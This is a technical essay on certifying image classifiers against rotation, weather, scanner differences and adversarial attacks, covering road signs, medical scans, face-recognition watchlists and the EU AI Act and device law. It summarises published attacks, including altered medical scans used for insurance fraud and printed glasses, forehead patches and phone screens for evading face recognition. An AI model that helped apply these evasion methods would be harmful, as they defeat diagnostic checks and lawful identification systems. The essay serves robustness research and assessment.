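Kouvaros and Lomuscio call a network locally transformationally robust for an image if the label it assigns stays the same for every setting of a transformation within a stated range. Changing contrast and brightness, for example, multiplies each pixel by one number and adds another. They encoded such transformations as extra layers in front of the network, so that a complete verifier could search for a setting that changes the label.

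They tried this on a network of 1,481 units for handwritten digits, with 100 correctly classified pictures and a limit of 200 seconds for each. When the digit could shift by up to one pixel in each direction, the verifier settled only five pictures in time, and the network was robust for none of those five. When the contrast could change by 1% along with a slight brightening, it settled all 100, and the network was robust for only two. Across all the ranges of shifts, size changes and contrast changes, the number of pictures proved robust never exceeded seven. Some of the failures may be artificial. To allow for movements by fractions of a pixel, the method also lets every pixel vary within a norm ball, and a counterexample may owe more to that ball than to the transformation. (The counts are also hard to reconcile. Seven pictures were robust when the digit could shrink by a factor of 2 to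 9, but none when the factor was 2 or 3, although only three pictures were undecided there.)

DeepG, a later program, avoids the norm ball by working out how each pixel changes as the picture turns. Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 0.20 at 0 degrees, 0.50 at 1 degree and 0.60 at 2 degrees. DeepG proceeds in three steps:

1. It finds the highest straight line that lies on or below the samples, here 0.20 + 0.20θ for an angle θ.
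2. It calculates how fast the gap between the pixel and the line can change, say by at most 0.4 per degree.
3. It cuts the range into pieces, here 20 pieces of 0.1 degrees, and checks the gap at the middle of each. If the smallest gap is 0.01, the true gap can be no lower than 0.01 − 0.4 × 0.05 = −0.01, so it lowers the line by 0.01.

The line 0.19 + 0.20θ is then a guaranteed lower limit at every angle, including those that DeepG never sampled. An upper line works the same way. With two such lines for every pixel, a verifier can use linear bound propagation as it does for norm balls.

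Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, a paper from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, replaced the slow parts with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. They reran DeepG and compared it with their version, Super-DeepG, on 100 test images. For CIFAR-10 pictures turned by up to 10 degrees either way, both certified 65%, with a clean accuracy of 74%. DeepG needed 2,390 seconds per picture and Super-DeepG 7.6, or 1.9 with fewer samples. (DeepG ran on an older ordinary processor, which accounts for part of the difference.)

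On a reduced version of ImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of pictures for rotations of up to 5 degrees, in under four seconds each. DeepG could not handle such pictures. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) presents a faster program that uses looser bounds and can run during training. On CIFAR-10 networks trained this way, the program certified about 63% of pictures for the same 10-degree range, and the networks classified 80% of unaltered pictures correctly. On the networks from the DeepG comparison, which had no such training, it certified at most 23%.

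### Smoothing with turned and brightened copies

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certified wider ranges on full ImageNet by changing the random copies used in smoothing. To protect against changes in brightness, the program makes copies with random brightness shifts instead of random pixel noise. Two brightness shifts in a row add up to one shift, so an attacker can only move the centre of the random distribution. The formula for the radius then applies to a single number, the size of the shift. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 0.4 and at least 84.1% of all possible copies get the same label, the label cannot change for any shift of up to 0.4.

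This fails for rotation because each turn has to estimate values that fall between the old pixels, so turning a picture twice doesn't give the same pixels as turning it once by the combined angle. For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues therefore go back to adding noise to the pixels. For rotation, they sample many angles within the range, certify a small L2 ball around each turned picture, and calculate how far any picture between two sampled angles can lie from the nearest sampled one. If that distance is always smaller than the certified radius, the balls cover the whole range.

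The table compares certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images with the accuracy of the smoothed network and an ordinary network under the strongest attacks the team tried.

| Change | Certified accuracy | Smoothed network under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Contrast and brightness, ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
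| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

Smoothing helps greatly against changes in brightness and contrast. Under scaling attacks, the ordinary network was more accurate than the smoothed one, mainly because smoothing had reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 74.4% to 50.8%. A stronger attack might change that result, but on this evidence a manufacturer that adopted the smoothed network would have a proof of robustness but also more misread pictures.

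Certification took between 200 and 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image. The brightness formula lets values rise above pure white, but a real camera facing a low sun cuts them off at white and permanently loses the detail.

### Detectors

All these certificates apply to classifying a given picture, but a car first has to find the sign. It does this with an object detector, which returns labelled boxes, and a classifier's certificate doesn't help if the detector misses the sign. *PatchDEMUX* comes closer to covering detection by extending patch certificates to networks that list several objects in a picture, but these networks don't output the objects' locations.

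Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues want to verify software that finds the runway during landing, and they name object detection as their next step. Robustness is harder to define for detection than for classification, because rotating an image moves the correct box but doesn't change the correct label. A proof therefore has to account for how the correct box moves and specify how far the predicted box may be from it.

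### Fog, rain and snow

Rotation has an exact formula, apart from the choice of how to fill in the pixels. Because weather has no such formula, a verifier needs a model of how weather changes an image, and the proof covers only the images that this model can produce.

Light fog is the easiest case. In the textbook formula, fog mixes the colour x of an object with the colour A of the fog:

observed colour = t·x + (1 − t)·A,

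where t is the share of light that gets through. For a flat sign, t is nearly the same at every point, so fog acts as a change of contrast and brightness, which existing methods can already certify. Take fog in which contrast falls to 5% at 200 metres, with a light grey A of 0.8. For a sign 30 metres away, t is about 0.64. Contrast therefore falls by 36% and brightness rises by 0.29, both within the ±40% that Li's team certified. Beyond about 34 metres the loss of contrast exceeds 40% and a certificate for that range no longer applies. A car at 50 km/h covers those 34 metres in about two and a half seconds.

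The formula leaves out patchy fog, headlight glow and drops on the lens. Li and colleagues tested a smoothed network on ImageNet pictures with about 20 kinds of artificial damage, including fog, snow and frost, at the highest strength. It classified 21.9% correctly, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary network and 25.7% for one trained on varied distortions but with no formal guarantee. The smoothed network's certificates covered a combination of blur, shifts, and changes in brightness and contrast, but not this damage.

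Snow and rain are harder because each flake or drop has its own position, size and brightness. A patch certificate would cover a single lump of snow stuck to a sign, whatever its colour, as long as it fits within the stated square. To certify against ten separate falling flakes, however, *PatchCleanser* would have to classify the picture correctly under every combination of 20 masks. With 36 mask positions, 20 masks could hide more than half of the picture, even if the flakes were tiny.

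A developer can also learn the perturbation set from photographs, by training an image generator that takes a clear picture and a few numbers and returns the same scene in bad weather. The developer then tries to prove that the label stays the same for every setting of those numbers within a range. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) uses such a generator for changes that include rotation and shifts. On 100 handwritten digits, its limits on the pixel values were about 40% narrower than DeepG's, and it took 0.2 seconds per picture instead of 2.

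Anyone can check a generator's rotated images against the exact formula, but can compare its snow images only with photographs. A generator trained on dry snow may never produce the wet snow that sticks to a sign, and a correct proof would then omit a common danger. A generator can also produce images so white that no driver could read the sign, and a failure on those would not count against the classifier.

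A manufacturer could test the weather model by photographing the same signs in clear and bad weather and counting how many bad-weather pictures fall inside the certified set, enlarged by a small norm ball to allow for camera noise. If 300 pictures all fell inside, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 1% on the share that falls outside. That limit would hold only for weather like that in the photographs, so the guarantee would again depend on test data.

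Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that this dependence is unavoidable. They say nobody can yet expect formal proofs of safety for systems as complex as automated vehicles, and recommend checking continuously in use whether the assumptions behind a system still hold. That advice suits weather certificates, because a car that can estimate visibility could rely on its sign reader while the fog is within the certified range, and slow down or use a stored map when it is not.

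## Medical images: attacks, scanner differences and the law on devices

Hospitals take images under more controlled conditions than cars do, because staff position the patient and set the exposure by a fixed procedure. These controlled conditions also help attackers. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that an altered scan, unlike stickers on a stop sign, does not have to work in changing light or from several angles.

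### Attacks on three diagnostic classifiers

Finlayson's team trained three classifiers modelled on well-known systems of the time: one for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. All three started from the same published ImageNet network.

The team used projected gradient descent with 20 steps and let each pixel value change by at most 0.02, which is about five grey levels if the values run from 0 to 1. They also optimised a visible patch to work on any picture. They computed each attack once on the target network and once on a second network of the same design, trained separately. The table shows accuracy.

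| Pictures | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint changes, target network | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Faint changes, second network | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, target network | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial patch, second network | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from an ordinary picture | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The networks' average confidence stayed above 90% on the faintly altered images, so rejecting uncertain answers would not have helped much. The attacks through a second network assume that the attacker knows the target network's design. Finlayson and colleagues thought this assumption realistic because nearly all successful medical classifiers were adaptations of a few public networks.

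The 92.1% accuracy for X-rays with an ordinary patch is misleading, because the area under the curve (AUC) was only 0.539. Medical researchers usually report AUC as well as accuracy. It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. The high accuracy probably reflects a large share of healthy patients.

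These networks are old, but *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* lists later studies in which attacks also sharply reduced the accuracy of classifiers for X-rays and CT scans.

### Who would attack a diagnosis

Finlayson and colleagues expected the attackers to be people inside the health system with money at stake. Their examples, which they called hypothetical, mostly assume that an insurer or regulator relies on a classifier to check what doctors and companies report:

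- A dermatologist paid per operation alters pictures of moles so that the insurer's classifier approves surgery.
- A company testing a cancer drug alters scans so that the tumours appear to shrink.
- An insurer alters retinal pictures so that fewer patients qualify for an operation it has to cover.

Fraud of this kind doesn't require adversarial examples, but they make it easier to conceal. The paper mentions a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year sentence after more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. A fraudster who submits another patient's scan risks discovery, because retinas and X-rays are almost as individual as fingerprints. A faintly altered scan still matches the right patient. If the fraudster alters only borderline cases, even an expert who reviews them may not notice.

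A cheaper defence than a robust classifier is for the scanner to store a hash, a short code computed from the image file, as soon as it takes the picture. Any later change to the file produces a different code, so comparing the codes detects perturbations of any size without reducing diagnostic accuracy. This fails if the attacker acts before the picture is taken, for instance by fixing an adversarial patch to the camera lens.

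Article 15 of the AI Act covers attacks by "unauthorised third parties". A doctor who uses the classifier every day may not fit that description, although doctors are among the most likely attackers in these examples.

### A pneumonia classifier that recognised the hospital

Differences between hospitals can make a classifier less accurate without any attack, and this can affect every patient at a new site. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The 158,323 images came from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table shows the networks' AUC on X-rays not used in training.

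| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the pooled test set but did much worse on each source separately, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A program that ranked patients only by hospital would have scored 0.861 on the pooled set. A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both sources.

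To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on new pictures from those two sources and 0.732 on pictures from Indiana, which was not used in training. When they set the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score on the two training sources rose to 0.899, but the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

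With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network trained on both sources correctly cleared 70.6% of healthy patients in the pooled test set but only 23.0% in Indiana. It would have flagged about 2,900 healthy people there while finding 38 of the 39 with pneumonia. The pooled figure was misleading even for the NIH, where the same network cleared only 23.4%.

The study's Indiana scores are imprecise because they rest on only 39 cases, and the 95% interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The labels also differed, because Mount Sinai X-rays were counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Scores dropped significantly in only three of the five comparisons between a network's own hospitals and other hospitals.

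Other classifiers have relied on similar shortcuts. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) describes a hip fracture system that relied mostly on patient traits and hospital procedures, and a melanoma system influenced by surgeons' pen marks on the skin. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a classifier whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on another dataset. The drop was smaller for the brain tumour classifier in *A Verifiable Framework for Brain Tumor Classification*, which scored 97.42% on scans from its own hospital and 94.82% on an outside collection.

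A local robustness certificate would probably not have exposed the pneumonia classifier's shortcut. A network that identifies the hospital from features across the image can assign the same label throughout a small norm ball, and the shortcut can make that label wrong at every point. For a hospital deciding whether to buy a classifier, a test on its own patients seems more urgent than a proof against attacks.

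### Certified outlines of organs and moles

The first certificates for medical images covered segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, for example as lung or background. Doctors use the resulting outlines to measure organs and tumours. In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), Laousy, Araujo and colleagues applied randomised smoothing to each pixel. They put a published diffusion model in front of an ordinary segmentation network to remove the noise that smoothing adds, as Carlini and colleagues had done for ImageNet.

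The program labels every pixel in 100 noisy copies of the picture and counts the labels for each pixel separately. It certifies a pixel's label only if it can show that the pixel would get that label in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies, which gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.67σ. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels needs 262,144 of these tests. If each had a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, there could be about 262 false certificates per picture, so the program applies a stricter test that limits the chance of any false certificate in the whole picture to 0.1%.

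Laousy and colleagues measured the result with the Dice score, which is twice the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap, divided by the sum of their areas. Two regions of 1,000 pixels each that share 900 have a score of 0.9. The table shows the certified scores for the best of their three networks.

| L2 radius | Lungs | Heart | Collarbones | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee, clean pictures | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | – |
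| 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.77 |

Certified scores were lower for colonoscopy pictures, at 0.45 in one setting. An older method, which trains the segmentation network on noisy pictures, had slightly higher certified scores on the chest X-rays at the smallest radius. But that training lowered its score for lungs on clean pictures from 0.97 to 0.91, and its certified scores fell almost to zero at radius 0.67.

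The scores leave out pixels on which the program abstains. For the chest X-rays, the share of these pixels rose from 5% to 12% as the radius grew. Many of them lie along the edges of organs, where a doctor most needs the outline to be right. The results are also worst for small structures, which is discouraging for outlining early tumours, since these are closer in size to a collarbone than to a lung.

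The certified changes are as faint as those for ImageNet. A radius of 0.67 allows each pixel in a single-channel image of 512 by 512 pixels to change by about a third of a grey level, if the change is spread evenly.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended certificates to other outputs. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to a model that answers written questions about medical images.

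Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, tried to limit how far an attack can distort a classifier's confidence. This matters because a doctor may order another test if the program is 60% sure and none if it is 95% sure. A classifier is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. For each band of confidence, the method computes an upper limit on the difference between confidence and accuracy:

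limit = measured difference + allowance for sampling error + L × R.

R is the L2 radius of the attack, which was 0.1 in all the experiments, and L is the fastest rate at which confidence changes with distance for any picture in the band. Suppose the measured difference is 0.04 and the band contains 200 pictures, so the sampling allowance is about 0.10. If L is 0.5, the last term is 0.05 and the limit is 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.19. Answers given with 90% confidence should then be right at least 71% of the time, even under attack.

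Fillioux and colleagues tested this on 11 medical tasks, including blood cells, retinas and skin. The method leaves the classifier unchanged, so accuracy on clean images stays the same. On the eight tasks where the test pictures resembled the earlier data, the limit held for 90% to 99% of the confidence bands. On the other three, where the data differed, it held much less often, and with one common type of network it held for only 23% to 57% of the bands, depending on the attack.

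A strict proof would have no such exceptions on the pictures it covers. *CalCErt* has them partly because it estimates L from the slope of the confidence at the original picture, and the slope can be steeper a short distance away. The limits were also loose, missing the actual difference by an average of 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the two smaller vision transformers on the first eight tasks. Fillioux and colleagues call their work an exploratory first step, and an assessor should not accept it as a certificate.

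For the brain tumour classifier, "verifiable" refers to formal checks of its "decision traces". A correct trace does not show that the answer would stay the same if the scan changed.

### Which scanner differences have certificates

In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam argue that norm balls that let each pixel change independently have very little direct relevance to medical imaging. Real scanner effects usually change many pixels together.

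The best-studied example is the bias field, a smooth variation in brightness across the image. In MRI scans it commonly amounts to 10–20%, according to *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025). Smoothing certificates are far too small to cover it. If a bias field changes the pixel values of a 512 × 512 mid-grey image (pixel value 0.5) by 5% on average, the L2 distance is at least 0.025 × 512, or 12.8, which is 19 times the largest radius that Laousy's team certified.

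A verifier can handle the bias field directly, by treating it as an extra layer in front of the network. In a simple version, the new value of each pixel is

x′ = x(1 + au + bv),

where u and v give the pixel's position, from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other, and a and b lie between −0.05 and 0.05. Brightness can then vary by up to 20% across the picture. Because x is fixed, x′ is linear in a and b, and the verifier has to search over two numbers instead of 262,144. Splitting the inputs, which was hopeless for road signs, becomes practical because halving both ranges produces only four pieces.

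The program in *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) uses this kind of splitting and could analyse networks with up to 11 million parameters, including ones trained on a public collection of MRI scans. In *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023) found that interval bounds are often very loose for bias fields because they ignore how the formula links pixels. For example, interval bounds allow two opposite corners to be 10% brighter at once, although brightening one corner this way always darkens the other. Henriksen and Lomuscio trained networks with bounds that track these links, which raised certified robustness by up to 31%.

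Existing methods could cover a few other differences. A patch certificate could cover the small metal marker that technicians place next to a patient to show left and right. In the pneumonia study, however, removing the markers would not have hidden which hospital an X-ray came from, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each sufficient to identify it. Mount Sinai's emergency department also stored its X-rays with black and white reversed. A developer can check the effect of that reversal without a formal proof, by running the network once on the reversed image.

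*Strategies to Improve the Robustness and Generalizability of Deep Learning Segmentation* lists scanner makers, scanner types and scanning protocols among the main sources of variation in brain imaging. No existing certificate covers:

- a change to another manufacturer's scanner, with different detectors and image processing
- a software update that changes how the machine reconstructs or sharpens its pictures
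- a different protocol, such as a lower radiation dose, thicker slices or other MRI settings
- a different mix of patients and diseases

The first three have no agreed formula for building a perturbation set. A developer could train an image generator on patients scanned by two machines, as others have done for weather, but the proof would cover only differences like those between the two machines. The last is not a change to a picture, so only tests at other hospitals can address it. But even if a classifier had found all 39 pneumonia cases in Indiana, its true miss rate could still be up to about 8% by the 3/n rule.

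### Two laws for one device

In the EU, a diagnostic classifier is normally a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually falls into class IIa or higher, so a notified body has to assess it. That requirement also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the vast majority of devices that use AI are high-risk, and that only a narrow group, such as certain class I devices, may not be.

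Device makers wanted to be regulated under device law alone. Their industry association, MedTech Europe, argues in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that device law already sets rigorous requirements, and that a second set adds paperwork and delays treatment without making devices safer. The European Parliament agreed and proposed moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I, which already covers vehicles. The Council wanted both laws to apply. The agreement of 7 May 2026 adopted the Council's position, so manufacturers must also meet the AI Act's requirements from August 2028.

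The arguments for keeping both laws are consistency, since the AI Act is meant to set common requirements across sectors, and patient safety. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned in December 2026 that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. TÜV-Verband and MedTech Europe both have a financial interest, because some of TÜV-Verband's members carry out assessments and MedTech Europe's members pay for them.

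The industry's argument is stronger for scanner differences than for attacks. Device law already requires manufacturers to define a precise intended use, manage risks, validate the device and monitor it after sale, and a strict assessor could use these duties to demand tests on several makes of scanner. Device law also requires software to be repeatable and reliable, but unlike Article 15 it does not mention adversarial examples. Petersen and colleagues found that device law already demanded robustness, but that it was unclear how much, and that assessors differed in their methods and rigour. A second law with equally vague wording may not solve either problem.

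The joint guidance MDCG 2025-6, from June 2025, explains how the AI Act and device law fit together. It comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national device authorities meet, and the AI Board, the corresponding body for the AI Act. The guidance treats the two laws as complementary. A manufacturer can combine the evidence for both in one technical file, and high-risk status under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher class under device law. The guidance is not binding, and it predates the 2026 amendment, which set new starting dates.

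### The proposed reform of device law

The arrangement may change before it takes effect. On 16 December 2025 the Commission published COM(2025) 1023, a proposal to simplify the rules on medical devices and diagnostic tests. According to Taylor Wessing, it would make device law the main framework, and the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent. Notified bodies would check AI-specific requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment. The proposal contains much of what the Council later refused to include in the AI Act.

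Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the proposal would also relax the classification of certain devices and end the fixed five-year recertification cycle. Both changes could affect robustness. If a diagnostic program moved into a class that its maker can certify alone, it would no longer be high-risk under the AI Act's current test. Without a fixed renewal date, assessors would have no regular occasion to check whether a classifier still works on the scanners that hospitals have bought since its approval.

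The Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. It kept most of the Commission's text, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final version, and seven months before the vote the Council insisted that both laws should apply in parallel. Until they agree, a manufacturer preparing for 2028 has to plan for Article 15 without knowing whether it will still apply directly.

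## Face recognition in surveillance

A diagnostic classifier chooses from a list of diseases that its developer fixed before training. A police face recognition system uses a list of people that officers keep changing without retraining the network. Most passers-by are not on the list, so the right answer is usually "no match".

### Comparing a face with a watchlist

The network turns each picture of a face into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the face. Training moves embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people apart. As *ScoreShield* (2026) explains, the system scales each embedding to length 1 and compares pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings and lower for different ones. It reports a match if the similarity reaches a threshold. Because the embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between two of them equals 2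 − 2 × similarity, so a similarity threshold of 0.5 is the same as a distance threshold of 1.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it wrongly rejects. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation, the best systems have a false non-match rate below 1% at a false match rate of 0.01%.

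Those figures are for comparing one picture with one other, but a surveillance system compares every passer-by with the whole watchlist. With 1,000 people on the list and a false match rate of 0.01%, the chance of at least one false match for each passer-by is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, if the comparisons are independent. A station with 50,000 passengers a day would then have nearly 5,000 false alarms a day. The police can choose a stricter threshold, but the system will then miss more of the people they are looking for.

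Surveillance pictures are also much worse than passport photographs. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) reports results for a list of 202 people and for the same list with 10,000 strangers added. The share of searches that ranked the right person first fell from 62.0% to 48.4%. With the threshold set so that 1% of searches for unlisted people gave a false alarm, the system identified 46.1% of listed people using the shorter list and 38.0% using the longer one, so it missed more than half of them even without an attack.

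### The property to prove

Let h(x) be the embedding of picture x, let w₁ to wₙ be the pictures on the watchlist, and let τ be the distance threshold. Let Dᵢ(x) be the distance between h(x) and h(wᵢ). As before, S(x) is the set of altered pictures that the guarantee covers.

If the person in x is entry k on the list, a proof that no alteration causes a missed match has to show that

Dₖ(x′) ≤ τ for every x′ in S(x).

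If the person is not on the list, a proof that no alteration causes a false match has to show that

Dᵢ(x′) > τ for every x′ in S(x) and every entry i.

The second property contains one condition for each person on the list, so a proof doesn't cover anyone the police add later.

The network's Lipschitz constant, K, is the most that the embedding can move per unit of change in the picture. The embedding's distance to any entry changes by no more than the embedding moves, so the certified radius is the gap between the distance and the threshold τ, divided by K. If τ and K are both 1, a listed suspect whose embedding is 0.7 from the matching entry has a radius of 0.3, and a passer-by whose nearest entry is 1.2 away has a radius of 0.2. If the police add somebody who looks like the passer-by, at a distance of 1.05, the passer-by's radius drops to 0.05. A stricter threshold of 0.9 would raise the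 passer-by's radius to 0.15 but lower the suspect's to 0.2.

Some systems report only the closest entry. The suspect's picture must then also stay closer to the right entry than to any other, so the length of the list affects missed matches too. If the nearest wrong entry is 1.1 away, it is 0.4 farther than the right one. An alteration could move the embedding away from the right entry and towards the wrong one at the same time, so the radius is only half that difference and falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

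### Attacks on face matching

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif et al., 2016) showed that glasses with a printed pattern on the frames could fool face recognition in the physical world, letting the wearer avoid recognition or pass for someone else. Avoiding a watchlist match is easier than impersonating someone, since the embedding only has to move away from one entry, in any direction.

Later attacks have used other parts of the face. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a forehead patch, tested on ten people, that also worked against a network not used to design it. Nearly all of the effect came from a narrow band just above the eyebrows. In *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), five volunteers each held a smartphone near the lower part of their face. The screen showed a pattern that a server had computed for them in at most an hour. When the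 attack worked, a commercial camera still detected a face but no longer recognised the authorised user.

These trials were small, and the camera was checking a claimed identity, not searching a watchlist. A surveillance camera may film someone for several seconds, and the disguise has to work in every usable frame. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) says that flat accessories work less well against commercial systems, and that attacking an unknown system without being able to query it remains a central challenge. It also describes three-dimensional designs that got past two access control systems and four commercial services for detecting fake faces.

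### Why few certificates exist

Certificates for face matching are rare, and none seems to cover a watchlist with a threshold. The closest work is *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022), by Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues. They used an image generator to change a face's pose, age, gender, smile and glasses, and set the limits by eye so that the face still looked like the same person.

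The first attacks targeted three public networks, using 5,000 generated faces and a database of 100,000. The best network identified 84.9% of the faces correctly and the worst 71.0%, and changes to the glasses contributed most to the errors. When the database grew from 5,000 to a million people, accuracy under attack fell from about 85% to about 70%. The choice of attack mattered more than the size of the database. Against the best network, one attack found about 750 successful alterations within the limits, and another found three.

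Pérez and colleagues then applied randomised smoothing to the five attributes instead of the pixels, and found that certified accuracy within the same limits was "remarkably low". They concluded that stronger attacks could fool the networks, but a missing certificate doesn't prove that a successful attack exists. Their proofs also assume that everyone is in the database, so they don't cover false alarms for people who aren't in it.

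Part of the difficulty is that ordinary smoothing counts votes for labels, and an embedding is not a label. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, average the embeddings of many noisy copies instead. They prove that this average can move only a limited distance when the picture changes, whatever network produced it. For embeddings of length 1, their result gives a certified radius of

R = 2σΦ⁻¹(½ + m/4),

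where m is the distance that the average can safely move. If m is 0.3 and σ is 0.5, R is about 0.19. With a threshold of 1, m cannot exceed 1, so R cannot exceed about 1.35σ, compared with 3.8σ for a vote over 100,000 copies. In practice m is smaller, because noise scatters the embeddings and brings their average closer to the threshold distance from every entry.

Such a radius is as useless against glasses as it is against stickers. If glasses changed 5% of the values in a 112 by 112 pixel colour picture by half their range, the L2 distance would be about 22, more than 100 times the radius.

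The alternative to smoothing is to build a network with a known, small K. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, point out that an unconstrained network can turn an arbitrarily small change in the picture into an arbitrarily large change in the embedding. They trained networks to keep K small but checked it only at random points near the training pictures, so they call the resulting robustness empirical, not certified. Scaling the embedding to length 1 is a problem for exact verifiers because it means dividing by a quantity that depends on the picture, and linear bounds can only approximate that division.

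Patch certificates would be better suited to attacks that use glasses. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) lists several designed for general image classification, including *PatchCleanser*. But a mask large enough to hide the glasses in the image also hides the eyes and eyebrows, and the system may then find no match for anyone.

### What the AI Act allows

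Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as it stands after the July amendment. Article 5 bans the police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
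- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- finding someone suspected of one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years

Even then, a member state must first pass a law that allows such use. The police may look only for specific people, and they need permission from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without permission if they request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results.

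The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage. Article 26 generally requires the police to get permission within 48 hours when they search such footage for a suspect or a convicted person. They do not need permission to identify a potential suspect for the first time if they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. For both live and recorded searches, the Act forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

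Annex III classifies all remote biometric identification systems as high-risk where their use is lawful, so Article 15 will apply to them from December 2027. The annex exempts systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, like the camera in the smartphone experiment.

Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification system's match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities, so it may not apply where a mistake can lead to an arrest.

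Having two people compare the same pair of photographs is also a weak check. The system selects the listed person who looks most like the one in the picture, so both reviewers may make the same mistake. They offer even less protection against missed matches, because the system gives them nothing to review. Article 12 requires the system to log the pictures that led to a match but doesn't require it to log the others, so a successful evasion may leave no record.

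### The assessment route in Article 43

Under Article 43, a provider of a biometric system may assess its own product only if it has applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute specifications, to show that the product meets the Act's technical requirements. If no such standard exists, or the provider has applied only part of one, it must have a notified body examine its quality management and technical documentation. Providers of other Annex III systems assess their own products.

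The EU has not yet cited a standard for robustness. The existing standard on quality management is not a substitute, because the Act treats quality management separately from the technical requirements. A provider of face identification software therefore could not currently use self-assessment.

The lack of a standard therefore leads to more outside scrutiny but leaves the assessor without an agreed measure of robustness. One notified body might ask for tests with printed glasses, while another might accept the false match rate on clean photographs. The provider may choose any notified body, so it has a reason to pick the less demanding one.

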